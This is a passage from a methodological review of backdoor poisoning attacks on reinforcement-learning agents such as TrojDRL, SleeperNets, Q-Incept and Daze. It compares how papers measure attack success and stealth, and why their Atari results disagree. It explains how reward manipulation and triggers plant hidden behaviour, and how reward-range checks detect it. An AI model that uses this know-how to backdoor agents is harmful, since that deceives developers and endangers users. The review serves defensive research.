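The base rate was much higher, 23% to 25%, in Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is a cross of five lava squares and backdoored agents succeeded 93% of the time. The scoring rule may explain why clean agents, which reached the goal in practically every ordinary episode, seemed to walk into the cross so often. An agent can sometimes reach the goal without seeing the cross, and Ashcraft and colleagues then count normal behaviour as correct, so some of the clean agents' "successes" were probably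 episodes in which they reached the goal as usual.

The 93% also covers only agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected because their training had worked. In a wider set of experiments on Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 backdoored agents reached the bad outcome in at least 95% of triggered episodes. They did not select the driving agents by success, and 239 of 240 met the same standard, so the 98% for driving is a better guide to what an attacker could expect from one training run.

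### How long the trigger stays on

Every measure of harm except time to failure depends on how long the tester shows the trigger, and at which moments. In the *BAFFLE* experiments, the researchers showed the trigger for 20 of the 1,000 steps in a Half-Cheetah episode. The return fell by an average of 12.9% across nine training algorithms when they spread those steps evenly through the episode, and by 53.9% when the steps were consecutive. Even 100 triggered steps, one in every ten, reduced the return by less (36.2%) than 20 consecutive ones. A likely reason is that a running robot can recover from one bad movement but not from a long series of them.

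Showing the trigger for longer also did more damage in the robot contests. In Run to Goal with four-legged robots, the victim won 40.9% of games when its opponent showed the trigger for 5 steps, 31.7% for 10 steps and 5.0% for 100 steps.

Duration also affects how much the choice of target action matters. Vyas and colleagues varied the target action for InfrectroRL in four games and found that every choice cut the return by a similar amount. They suggest that an agent repeating any single move ends up stuck in a corner or in one spot. No-Op can still be harmless in Breakout if it lasts only a few steps, because the agent loses the game only when it keeps standing still.

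Showing the trigger at a few well-chosen moments can do more harm than showing it for a long stretch. Cui and colleagues report attack sparsity, the share of states during testing in which the trigger appears. On Breakout, BadRL showed its trigger in 0.47% of states, or about seven in a game of 1,500 steps, and its AER was 84.90%. They let TrojDRL show its trigger in consecutive states, up to twice as many as BadRL used. In a game of that length, TrojDRL would have had about 14 triggered states, fewer than the 24 that Kiourti and colleagues needed on average to make their agent lose one life. An AER of 3.13% for TrojDRL would therefore be unsurprising, and it would reflect the limit on the trigger as much as the quality of the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues followed the same testing method but left sparsity out of their table, so readers can't tell how much of the variation in its AERs comes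 from how long the trigger was on.

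## How is performance without the trigger measured?

Researchers define stealth, the attacker's second aim, with a formula, but report a slightly different measure in their tables. On the game Frogger, the two measures rank four attacks in almost exactly opposite orders.

### The stealth objective

The formula compares a backdoored agent with a clean one in the ordinary game, where the trigger never appears:

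value gap = average over states s of | V⁺(s) − V(s) |

V⁺(s) is the backdoored agent's expected return from state s, and V(s) is the clean agent's. The bars denote absolute value, so a difference of −10 counts as 10. The attacker tries to make the absolute difference as small as possible.

Suppose a clean agent can expect to score a further 50, 30 and 10 points from three states, and a backdoored agent 40, 40 and 10. The differences are −10, 10 and 0, which average zero. Averaging their absolute values instead gives 6.7, because better play in one state then can't cancel out worse play in another.

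The formula in the Q-Incept paper compares one backdoored policy with one clean policy, while the formulas in the SleeperNets and Daze papers also average over training runs. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing more effective triggers, only requires the performance gap between the two policies to stay below a fixed margin. The attacker can then concentrate on raising the attack success rate.

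Any such margin has to allow for random variation between training runs. If agents' average scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the scores of two clean agents trained with different seeds will differ by about 1.13σ on average. A margin much smaller than that would reject many clean agents.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent that learned perfectly under attack by SleeperNets, Q-Incept or Daze would also play the ordinary game perfectly, so the gap would be zero. Real agents don't learn perfectly, so researchers have to measure how well they play the ordinary game.

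### The three figures in the tables

As with the attack success rate, nobody can average over every state of an Atari game, so researchers report one of three simpler figures.

| Figure | Meaning | Reported by | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign return | Backdoored agent's average return from the start of a game | Rathbun and colleagues (Q-Incept and Daze papers) | 100 trajectories, 5 training seeds |
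| Benign return ratio | Backdoored agent's return divided by a clean agent's, capped at 100% | Rathbun and colleagues (SleeperNets paper) | Episodes played during training, 3 training seeds |
| Clean data accuracy | Backdoored agent's performance relative to a clean agent's | Vyas and colleagues | 150 test episodes |

The term "clean data accuracy" comes from image classification, where it means the share of ordinary images that a program labels correctly. For a game-playing agent, it means the share of the clean return that the agent keeps, which isn't an accuracy. The TrojDRL agent that kept 78.04% of the clean return on the game Q\*bert could have chosen quite different moves from a clean agent.

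All three figures are measured from the start of a game, whereas the formula averages over every state. The return from the start includes whatever happens later, but rare situations hardly affect it. A backdoored agent that can no longer handle one rare position could therefore have a normal benign return but a large value gap in that position.

### Discounted values and game scores

In the formula, and in the definition of benign return, value is discounted. The published numbers can't be. Rathbun and colleagues report a benign return of 17,322 for clean agents on Q\*bert. Standard Atari training keeps each reward between 0 and 1, as Rathbun and colleagues note in the Q-Incept paper. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is therefore

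1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The 17,322 must be an ordinary game score, with no discounting or clipping of rewards. This fits Rathbun and colleagues' use of CleanRL for training, since the open-source library's standard Atari script records the score before it clips the rewards.

Two agents with very different scores can have nearly the same discounted return. Suppose a clean agent scores one point every ten steps for 1,500 steps, and a backdoored agent does the same but loses its last life after 500 steps. Their scores are 150 and 50, but their discounted returns from the start are 9.46 and 9.40, because a point scored after step 500 is discounted to less than 1% of its value. Averaging over all states, as the formula does, partly corrects this because it includes returns measured from later states.

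Clipping also hides differences in reward size. Breakout's bricks are worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on the row, but after clipping every brick counts as 1. Breaking 30 bricks in the bottom rows scores 30 points and breaking 30 in the top rows scores 210, but both give a clipped return of 30. Reporting the game score is sensible because developers look at it, but the proofs of stealth are about the discounted value of the training rewards.

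Vyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for InfrectroRL, their weight-editing attack. They bound the difference in discounted return between the original agent and the edited one:

difference ≤ 2 r [ γδ / (1 − γ)² + B / (σ_f (1 − γ)) ]

In this bound, r is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. δ is an upper limit on how far the two agents' probabilities for the next state can differ at any step. B measures how strongly the edited connections affected the original agent's output, and σ_f is the amount of randomness in its actions.

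With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound's first term alone is 19,800 × δ. The discounted returns of any two agents can differ by at most 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.005. The proof also assumes continuous actions and a simple network without the convolutional layers that Atari agents normally use. The evidence that InfrectroRL is stealthy on Atari therefore comes from the measured scores.

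### Training curves and test games

For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues measured the return while the agent was still training. They chose this measure because the developer sees the same curve and would notice if it looked wrong. They describe the return as discounted, but readers can't check this from the table because it shows only ratios.

A training curve only approximates performance without the trigger, and it is less accurate for some attacks than for others. TrojDRL and BadRL insert the trigger while the agent is playing, so their training returns reflect some moves that the trigger caused. SleeperNets alters the record of an episode after the agent has finished playing it, so the agent never encounters the trigger during play.

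Including triggered steps in the benign return could matter in Car Racing, where the attacker could add the trigger to up to five steps in every thousand. The target action was "turn right", which easily makes the car spin out. TrojDRL had an attack success rate of 73.0% there and a benign return ratio of only 26.6%, the lowest in the main table. At a weaker setting, its success rate was 18.1% and its ratio was 96.2%. The stronger setting may have made the agent drive worse in general, or the agent may have driven well until a trigger made it turn. BadRL had a success rate of 44.1% and a ratio of 98.1%, which suggests that a few forced turns don't necessarily reduce the return much. Testing the agents without the trigger would show which explanation is right.

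The 100-trajectory tests of the later attacks depend on how the game software adds randomness. One method, sticky actions, repeats the previous action instead of the agent's choice with some probability, often 25%, at each step. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves then does badly. Another method, random starts, runs the game for a random number of steps before the agent takes over.

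All the Atari games in the SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze papers are "NoFrameskip-v4" versions, such as BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4, which have no sticky actions. But CleanRL's standard Atari script randomizes the start of each game by doing nothing for up to 30 steps. PPO agents also sample their moves, so their games would vary even from identical starts.

The lack of sticky actions may affect the comparison between attacks. Daze imposes random moves during training, which gives its agents some practice at recovering from moves they didn't choose. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this acts like a known technique for making agents robust and may explain Daze's high benign returns. If they are right, Daze agents might have a larger advantage in games with sticky actions, where agents constantly have to recover this way.

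### When playing better counts against an attack

The formula penalises any difference from a clean agent, including better play, but Rathbun and colleagues treat a higher benign return as better when they report results. In the Q-Incept paper they print the highest benign return for each environment in bold, and in the Daze paper they write that Daze "greatly out-performs all prior methods" on average benign return.

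Matching the clean agent's score and scoring as high as possible can conflict, because real clean agents play imperfectly and a backdoored agent could score higher. If the clean agent played perfectly, the two aims would be the same, since a backdoored agent could only match it or do worse.

Frogger is the clearest case. The first two columns of numbers below come from the Daze paper, with σ in brackets after each benign return. The last column estimates the average gap in score between one agent of each kind and one clean agent, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that σ is the spread between training runs.

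| Agents | Benign return (σ) | Difference from clean average | Expected distance from one clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 479.8 (88.1) | +99.4 | 130 |
| SleeperNets | 476.6 (105.0) | +96.2 | 136 |
| Q-Incept | 437.9 (10.4) | +57.5 | 86 |
| TrojDRL | 373.2 (13.3) | −7.2 | 72 |
| Clean | 380.4 (89.1) | 0 | 101 |

Daze ranks best and TrojDRL worst by benign return, but the order is exactly reversed when attacks are ranked by distance from the clean average. The last column is closer to the formula because it compares individual agents before averaging. TrojDRL also ranks first in that column, but SleeperNets drops just behind Daze.

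The last column also shows that a TrojDRL agent is typically closer to a clean agent (72 points) than a second clean agent would be (101 points), because TrojDRL's scores vary so little from run to run. An attack therefore does better on this formula if it produces consistent agents, even if the clean agents are inconsistent. With a margin of 100 points, like Li and colleagues', TrojDRL and Q-Incept would pass and ordinary training would narrowly fail.

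The pattern for Daze is the opposite in Breakout, where its agents average 465.6 points and clean agents average 476.5. TrojDRL's agents average 495.2, which is higher than Daze's but farther from the clean average.

The better measure depends on what the attacker worries a developer will notice. A developer who simply wants a high score has no reason to reject an agent for playing too well, so only lost points matter. TrojDRL would then be the only attack on Frogger with any loss in its average. A developer who knows what score to expect might find a surprisingly high one suspicious, so the absolute difference is better in that case. A signed difference, such as +99.4 or −7.2, works for both cases and requires one extra column.

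### How ratios mislead

On Frogger, the four benign returns are 126%, 125%, 115% and 98% of the clean average. Capping them at 100%, as Rathbun and colleagues did for SleeperNets, would give 100%, 100%, 100% and 98%. The capped ratio measures only lost points, so it hides how far the other three returns are above the baseline. If most of the attacked agents outscore the clean ones by a wide margin, the clean agents may have been unusually weak.

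The researchers must have capped the average ratio rather than each run's ratio, because SleeperNets has a ratio of 100% on Breakout with a σ of 24.1%. If they had capped each run first, an average of 100% would have required every run to be at 100%, and σ would have been zero. The true Breakout average could therefore be 100% or 130%. On Q\*bert, all three attacks have a ratio of 100%, so the table doesn't show which scored highest.

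Vyas and colleagues may also have capped their figures at 100%. Four of their 24 values for clean data accuracy are exactly 100.00%. Two are for Pong, where the maximum winning margin is 21 points, so an exact tie is plausible. The other two are InfrectroRL's results on Breakout and Space Invaders, where scores vary so much that two averages would rarely agree to four digits.

Negative scores distort ratios just as they distort the attack effectiveness rate. In Reacher, a task in which a robot arm must touch a target, every return is negative, and the best returns are those closest to zero. Rathbun and colleagues report the raw returns for this task, which avoids the problem. The next table shows the ratios these returns would have given.

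| Agents | Benign return on Reacher | Ratio to clean return | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | −5.1 | 94% | 94% |
| SleeperNets, adapted to continuous actions | −5.3 | 98% | 98% |
| Clean | −5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL, adapted to continuous actions | −15.8 | 293% | 100% |

The worst agents have the highest ratio, and after capping they appear to play exactly as well as clean agents. Daze's agents are the best of the four but appear to have lost 6% of their performance.

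Scores near zero also make the ratio misleading. If a half-trained clean agent averages 0.5 points in Pong and a backdoored one averages −1, the ratio is −200%, although they are only 1.5 points apart on a 42-point scale. Even with positive scores, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 20 points to 16 in Pong gives a ratio of 80%. If points are counted from −21, the worst possible score, the same fall is from 41 to 37 and the ratio is 90%. Measuring both scores from that of an agent that moves at random is a reasonable compromise, because such an agent has learned nothing.

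### The error of a ratio

The clean return in the denominator is itself an estimate, from a handful of training runs. Treating it as exact makes the ratio look more precise than it is. If B is the average for backdoored agents, C the average for clean ones, and the two come from independent runs, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

SE(B/C) ≈ (B/C) × √[ (SE_B / B)² + (SE_C / C)² ]

The standard error of each average is its σ divided by the square root of the number of runs. The approximation works only when C is many standard errors away from zero, so it does not work for the half-trained Pong agent.

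TrojDRL's result on Frogger shows how much the denominator can matter. Taking σ as the spread between five training runs:

- SE_B = 13.3 / √5 = 5.9 points, or 1.6% of 373.2
- SE_C = 89.1 / √5 = 39.8 points, or 10.5% of 380.4
- SE of the ratio = 0.981 × √(0.016² + 0.105²) = 0.104

The ratio is therefore 98.1%, with a standard error of 10.4 percentage points. Treating the clean average as exact would have given a standard error of 1.6 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the unattacked agents.

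The same clean average appears in all four Frogger ratios, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction. If the average were one standard error higher, at about 420, Daze's ratio would fall from 126% to 114%, and TrojDRL's from 98% to 89%. Adding more runs of one attack wouldn't reduce this error, so extra runs should go to the clean agents first.

The baseline for SleeperNets may have been even less certain. Rathbun and colleagues write that they first trained "an agent" without poisoning in each environment. If that means a single agent, the baseline's standard error is the full σ, because there are no other agents to average over. In the Daze experiments, σ for clean agents on Q\*bert was 1,773 points, or about 10% of the average. A ratio based on one such agent could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low even if the attack had no effect.

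InfrectroRL allows a cleaner comparison because it alters an agent that has already finished training. Researchers can test the same agent before and after the edit, so luck in training affects both scores equally and only variation between games remains. If Vyas and colleagues used the unedited agent as their baseline, InfrectroRL's clean data accuracy of 85.21% on Q\*bert reflects only damage from the edit and variation between games. TrojDRL's 78.04% on the same game could reflect damage from the attack, an unlucky training run, or an unusually good clean agent.

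## What do the published Atari experiments report, and why do they disagree?

TrojDRL's attack success rate (ASR) on Breakout is between 98% and 100% in four papers and 26.90% in a fifth. SleeperNets has an ASR of 0% on Frogger in one paper and 100% in another, although the same research group ran both tests with the same target action and poisoning rate. A good explanation for the gap on Frogger is that one of the papers limited the attacker to rewards that the game itself might have given. The gap on Breakout has several possible explanations, and the published details rule out only some of them.

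### The experiments in order

In 2019 Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents on six games: Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. They trained each agent for 80 million steps with a parallel actor-critic method, a close relative of A3C. Their attack, TrojDRL, replaces the game's reward in triggered states with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. The backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. Kiourti and colleagues report only this range for all six games and don't name the target actions or say how many agents they trained.

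BadRL (2023), the attack that uses its trigger only in the most dangerous states, also adjusts the trigger's appearance to suit the agent. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of backdoors in a real wheeled robot, describes BadRL as achieving high attack success with far fewer altered samples. In other researchers' tests, its success varied by game. Using a fixed trigger, Rathbun and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.3% on Breakout but only 47.2% on Q\*bert. Vyas and colleagues measured 89.92% and 49.76% on the same two games, and at least 99.8% on four others. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues suggest that BadRL with a fixed trigger does poorly because the most important states are also the hardest to poison.

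SleeperNets (2024) changes the reward by an amount that depends on how well the agent does afterwards, so that the agent gains by obeying the trigger even when this ruins the game. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on Breakout and Q\*bert, along with four tasks outside Atari. They used PPO, the target action "right", three training seeds and a poisoning rate of at most 0.03%. SleeperNets reached an ASR of 100% on both Atari games. Because the attack paused whenever its ASR reached 100%, it altered only about 0.001% of the training steps on Breakout. TrojDRL reached 99.8% on Breakout and 98.4% on Q\*bert without overriding any of the agent's moves.

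For Q-Incept (2025), Rathbun and colleagues added a rule that altered rewards must lie between the lowest and highest rewards the attacker has seen in the game. To compensate, the attack also changes the recorded action in roughly half of the Atari steps it poisons. They tested it with PPO on Q\*bert, Frogger, Pacman and Breakout, using five seeds, 100 test episodes and two poisoning rates per game. At the higher rate, ASR was 100% on all four games. At the lower rate, it stayed at 100% on Q\*bert and Breakout but fell to 89.5% on Frogger and 60.1% on Pacman.

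Vyas and colleagues tested their two attacks on the TrojDRL games, with Beam Rider in place of Crazy Climber. TrojanentRL, which uses the same kind of actor-critic training as TrojDRL and a nearly identical poisoning rate, had an ASR that ranged from 23.46% to 100%. InfrectroRL edits the weights of a finished PPO agent, so it has no poisoning rate, and its ASR was at least 99.25% on every game. These figures come from 150 test episodes. Vyas and colleagues give no standard deviations in the main table and don't say how many agents they trained for each figure.

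Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze (2026) on the four Q-Incept games with the same target actions, again with PPO, five seeds and 100 episodes. Daze's attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%.

The table summarises the main experiment for each new attack. BadRL is missing because the comparable figures for it come from other researchers' tests.

| Attack and source | Atari games | Algorithm | Target action | Poisoning rate | Seeds; test episodes | ASR |
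|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues | 6 | Actor-critic | Not named | As low as 0.025% | Not stated | 99–100% |
| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | 2 | PPO | Right | Up to 0.03% | 3; not stated | 100% |
| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | 4 | PPO | Right, down or No-Op | 0.3% (Breakout 0.1%) | 5; 100 | 100% |
| TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues | 6 | Actor-critic | Not named | 0.020–0.025% | Not stated; 150 | 23–100% |
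| InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues | 6 | PPO, edited after training | Not named | None | Not stated; 150 | 99–100% |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | 4 | PPO | Right, down or No-Op | 0.3%, plus up to 0.23% random-move steps | 5; 100 | 98–100% |

Five of the six new attacks score close to 100% in the papers that introduced them. The same attacks often do much worse as baselines in later papers, where researchers change the conditions.

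### How a limit on rewards turns 100% into 0%

Standard Atari training clips rewards to between 0 and 1, so an attacker who must stay within that range can give the agent a reward of at most 1 for taking the target action when the trigger appears.

One point is often too little. Suppose a Frogger agent can expect 8 more points after a safe move and none after a move that gets the frog run over. With a discount factor of 0.99, obeying a fatal trigger is worth 1 point and ignoring it is worth 0.99 × 8, or 7.92 points. An agent that has learned well will ignore it. In Breakout, with the ball far away, the agent can expect the same 8 points whether it moves or stands still, so obeying is worth 8.92 points and ignoring the trigger 7.92. In general, a one-point bonus is enough only if

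γ × (value after the best action − value after the target action) < 1

where γ is the discount factor and both values are in clipped, discounted points.

Rathbun and colleagues use an extreme example to prove that the reward limit can make the earlier attacks fail. The target action ends the game at once, while the other action earns one point at every later step. With γ = 0.99, ignoring the trigger yields a discounted return of 99, which no reward between 0 and 1 can outweigh. SleeperNets normally avoids the problem by cancelling out the future return, but this requires rewards far outside the game's range. On Q\*bert, SleeperNets and TrojDRL without the limit produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

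The next table compares the ASRs of both attacks with the limit, as reported in the Q-Incept paper, and without it, as reported in the Daze paper. The poisoning rate is 0.3%, except in the Breakout results with the limit, where it is 0.1%.

| Game and target action | SleeperNets, limited | SleeperNets, unlimited | TrojDRL, limited | TrojDRL, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger, down | 0.00% | 100.0% | 4.42% | 95.7% |
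| Pacman, No-Op | 11.3% | 100.0% | 13.5% | 98.6% |
| Q\*bert, right | 55.6% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 88.2% |
| Breakout, No-Op | 100% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The limit lowers the attack success rate by between 44 and 100 percentage points on three of the games and does not lower it on Breakout, roughly as the arithmetic predicts. The 0% on Frogger has a standard deviation of zero, so all five agents must have scored zero, and chance in training can't explain the result.

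It is a fairly safe inference that the Daze paper's baselines, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, are "unlimited". Rathbun and colleagues describe them as upper bounds for an attacker with full control over rewards, and they give SleeperNets the larger of the two reward sizes from its original, unlimited Atari tests. The two papers also use the same training software and the same number of training steps on each game. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested the limit more directly by imposing it on Q\*bert, and the ASRs of both older attacks dropped sharply.

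The limit on rewards doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When Rathbun and colleagues kept the limit but lowered the poisoning rate on Frogger from 0.3% to 0.1%, the ASR of SleeperNets rose from 0.00% to 45.92% and that of TrojDRL from 4.42% to 44.00%. ASR also rose with less poisoning on Pacman, but fell on Q\*bert, as one would expect. One possible reason for the rises is that an agent that sees the trigger more often has more chances to learn that obeying it earns less reward than ignoring it. If so, some of the success at the lower rate came from agents that hadn't yet learned this. The 0% ASR was measured at only one poisoning rate, so it doesn't show how SleeperNets performs on Frogger in general when rewards are limited.

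The figure that matters to a developer depends on where the attacker can interfere. If the attacker changes rewards before the training code clips them, clipping limits the changes automatically. If the attacker changes the stored record after clipping, the limit applies only if the developer checks for impossible values. Rathbun and colleagues point out that flagging any reward outside the game's range would catch both older attacks in their example with no false alarms. The 100% success rate for SleeperNets on Frogger therefore applies to a developer who doesn't make that check.

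The papers also define the normal range of rewards differently. Kiourti and colleagues assumed a range from −1 to 1, which allowed TrojDRL's penalty of −1. The Q-Incept rule excludes that penalty in a game where the lowest reward is zero, so TrojDRL can only withhold the bonus when an agent ignores the trigger.

### Results that match across papers

Some baseline results in the Daze paper are identical to results in the group's earlier papers, although the stated settings differ. The clearest case is Q-Incept. Rathbun and colleagues give its poisoning rate as 0.3% on every game, but all four benign returns and their standard deviations match the Q-Incept paper's results for the lower poisoning rate, which was 0.1% on three games and 0.05% on Breakout.

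| Game | Return in the Daze paper and in the Q-Incept paper at the lower rate (σ) | Return in the Q-Incept paper at the higher rate (σ) | ASR, Q-Incept paper, lower rate | ASR, Daze paper | ASR, Q-Incept paper, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 17,749 (1,380) | 18,381 (882) | 100% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Frogger | 437.9 (10.4) | 392.3 (37.4) | 89.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Pacman | 457.1 (87.3) | 583.0 (116.2) | 60.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
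| Breakout | 456.1 (19.7) | 460.8 (20.3) | 100% | 100.0% | 100% |

Eight numbers would not match to the last digit if the researchers had trained new agents at a different rate. The ASRs match less consistently. On Pacman, the Daze paper reports the same ASR as the earlier one for the higher rate. On Frogger, its ASR of 99.2% matches neither earlier figure, but the standard deviation of 1.16% is the same as for the earlier 89.5%, so one of the two averages may be a misprint.

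The comparison between Daze and Q-Incept depends on which Q-Incept results are used. In the Daze paper, Daze's agents outscore Q-Incept's on all four games, by 135 points on Pacman. Against the Q-Incept results for the higher rate, Daze's lead on Pacman shrinks to 9 points and Q-Incept leads by 329 points on Q\*bert, but Daze's lead on Frogger grows from 42 points to 88. The claim that Daze has much better returns than earlier attacks is therefore less secure than the table suggests, at least for Q-Incept.

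The Daze paper's ASRs for TrojDRL, 88.2% (σ 6.3%) on Q\*bert and 98.5% (σ 2.0%) on Breakout, also match earlier results. Rathbun and colleagues reported the same four numbers in the SleeperNets paper for the smaller of their two reward sizes. The SleeperNets tests used three seeds, a poisoning rate of 0.03%, the target action "right" on Breakout, and a version of TrojDRL that doesn't override the agent's moves. The settings in the Daze paper are five seeds, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, No-Op on Breakout, and a version that does override moves.

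If the TrojDRL results come from the earlier paper, the effect of the reward limit is still clear, because those experiments had no limit either. But the 98.5% result on Breakout would then be a reprint and add no new evidence that TrojDRL works on that game.

A third match is between clean agents in one paper and backdoored agents in another. In the Daze paper, DQN agents trained on Q\*bert without poisoning average 13,574 points (σ 910). The Q-Incept paper reports the same result for agents backdoored at a rate of 1%, while its clean agents average 13,724 (σ 974). The difference is small, but a baseline should come from clean agents. None of these matches shows how the numbers came to be repeated. The authors could settle the question by publishing the results of the individual training runs.

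### Why does TrojDRL score only 26.90% on Breakout in one paper?

The evidence that TrojDRL works on Breakout comes from two research groups. Kiourti and colleagues reported attack success rates of 99% to 100% in 2019. Rathbun and colleagues later measured 99.8% for the SleeperNets paper and 99.3% for the Q-Incept paper. Vyas and colleagues, however, report 26.90%.

The low figure is barely above the 25% expected from random moves, and correcting for chance reduces it to 2.5%. The backdoor was therefore almost absent from the agents that Vyas and colleagues tested, but these figures don't explain why.

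For the other games, the table gives the ASR of TrojDRL next to that of TrojanentRL, which manipulates rewards in much the same way. The third column shows how often an agent would take the target action if it chose uniformly at random among the game's standard actions.

| Game | Actions | Equal chance | TrojDRL | TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 25.0% | 26.90% | 29.86% |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 16.7% | 26.80% | 23.46% |
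| Q\*bert | 6 | 16.7% | 32.87% | 31.30% |
| Pong | 6 | 16.7% | 98.85% | 97.20% |
| Seaquest | 18 | 5.6% | 99.47% | 96.74% |
| Beam Rider | 9 | 11.1% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Both attacks work on the same three games and fail on the other three, so bad luck in training is an unlikely cause. Single runs do sometimes fail. At its weakest setting, SleeperNets averaged 76.2% on Q\*bert over three seeds, which fits two perfect runs and one at about 29%. But if each attack had failed on three of the six games by chance, the probability of both failing on the same three would be 1 in 20. Something the two attacks shared, in training or testing, is a more likely cause.

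Using a different version of TrojDRL wouldn't explain the failure. The weaker version, which doesn't override the agent's moves, reached 99.8% attack success in the SleeperNets tests. The untargeted version would produce about 25% on Breakout, but it would also produce about 17% on Pong, where Vyas and colleagues measured 98.85%.

The training algorithm is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Kiourti and colleagues succeeded with an actor-critic method, and Rathbun and colleagues succeeded with PPO. Vyas and colleagues trained TrojanentRL with the same actor-critic method as the original TrojDRL, for the same 80 million steps, and presumably trained their TrojDRL baseline the same way.

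Vyas and colleagues don't name the target action. The choice is very unlikely to matter much in Breakout, since TrojDRL succeeded with "right" in one paper and No-Op in another. The other two actions shouldn't be much harder to teach, because "left" is the mirror image of "right", and "fire", like No-Op, has no effect while the ball is in play.

The experiments differ in how many training steps they poisoned. TrojanentRL poisoned 20,000 steps on Breakout (0.025% of 80 million), the same as in the original TrojDRL experiments. TrojDRL needed fewer in the Q-Incept paper, where Rathbun and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.1% with 7,500 poisoned steps (0.05% of 15 million), even with limited rewards.

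Trigger size is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3-by-3-pixel patch and found that smaller patterns require more poisoning. Rathbun and colleagues used a 6-by-6 checkerboard, which covers four times the area. Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL's trigger as a white pixel in the corner of the image, which could mean one pixel or a small patch. If it was smaller than Kiourti's patch, 20,000 triggered steps may have been too few.

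A shortage of this kind can reduce an attack's success rate almost to chance. On Q\*bert, Q-Incept had an ASR of 98.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.03% but only 21.1% at 0.01%, not far above the 16.7% of random play. A trigger that is hard to see against some backgrounds could therefore leave an attack near 100% in three games and near chance in three others. InfrectroRL would avoid this problem because it writes the trigger directly into the network's weights, and Vyas and colleagues found that it worked at every trigger size they tried, from 1 to 12. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it, and the trigger for the TrojDRL baseline may have been different.

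Vyas and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of target actions "taken during triggered episodes". If they counted every step of an episode in which the trigger appeared only occasionally, even a perfect backdoor would score close to the base rate. But the same method would also have lowered the scores of InfrectroRL on Breakout and TrojDRL on Pong, which were 99.86% and 98.85%, so it could explain the low figures only if the trigger stayed on much longer in some tests than in others.

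The patch may also have been in only the newest frame during training and in all four frames during testing, or the reverse. Again, this mismatch would have to affect some games and not others.

The trigger still disrupted some of the agents in the failed cases. Those on Q\*bert and Space Invaders lost more than 70% of their return, which is consistent with a partly learned backdoor.

The papers show that TrojDRL can reach about 99% on Breakout with either training algorithm, whether or not it overrides the agent's moves. The 26.90% therefore reflects one implementation or test more than the attack itself. Using it as the baseline makes the new attacks in Vyas and colleagues' comparison look better. InfrectroRL leads TrojDRL on Breakout by 73 percentage points in their table, but by less than one point when compared with the 99.3% from the Q-Incept paper. To find the cause of the discrepancy,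 someone could run the same trained agents through both groups' tests, along with clean agents to measure the base rate.

### Why Breakout is a weak test on its own

All of these studies use Breakout, the game on which the reward-based attacks differ least. At the lower poisoning rate and with limited rewards, Q-Incept, SleeperNets and TrojDRL had ASRs of 100%, 100% and 99.1% on Breakout, but 100%, 20.0% and 15.4% on Q\*bert. A researcher who tested only on Breakout would conclude that the three attacks are equally effective and that limiting rewards is no defence.

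Rathbun and colleagues suggest that results differ between games mainly because a single move rarely matters in Breakout, so even a small bonus makes obeying the trigger worthwhile. In Frogger and Pacman, one wrong move can be fatal.

BadRL concentrates its attack on the few Breakout states in which a move matters. With the smaller reward size, Rathbun and colleagues measured an average ASR of 40.8% for BadRL on Breakout, compared with 98.5% for TrojDRL, which spreads its triggers over the whole game. Both attacks used the same fixed trigger, so the choice of states is a likely reason for the difference.

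Breakout isn't the easiest game for every attack, though. Daze had its lowest ASR there, 97.6%, compared with at least 99.3% on the other three games. The gap was wider for DQN agents. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Rathbun and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.5% on Q\*bert but 74.1% on Breakout, and raising the rate to 1% increased the ASR on Breakout to only 90.1%.

The same feature of the game probably explains this too. Daze punishes an agent that ignores the trigger by replacing its actions with random moves for eight steps, and it offers no bonus for obeying. In Breakout, those eight steps are often over before the ball comes back to the paddle, so the punishment tends to do little harm. In Frogger, they could easily kill the frog. Attacks that reward obedience therefore have an advantage over one that punishes disobedience in games where single moves don't matter.

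Good results on several Atari games can also be misleading, because researchers choose the target action as well as the game. In Frogger, "down" is a demanding target. The same attack might look much stronger with "up", which a good player often chooses anyway. No paper in this group reports the ASR of its main attack for every possible target action in a game. When Vyas and colleagues compared target actions for InfrectroRL, they measured only the score.

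Rathbun and colleagues concluded from the SleeperNets experiments that Breakout and Q\*bert are "highly susceptible to backdoor poisoning", and concentrated on tasks outside Atari, where the differences between attacks were larger. On the motorway-merging task, where the target action steers the car towards a likely collision, TrojDRL had an ASR of 57.2% and SleeperNets 100%, with no limit on rewards. Breakout could provide a harder test too if researchers also reported the ASR for only the states where the ball is about to reach the paddle and the target action would miss it.

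## What does the standard deviation in these tables describe?

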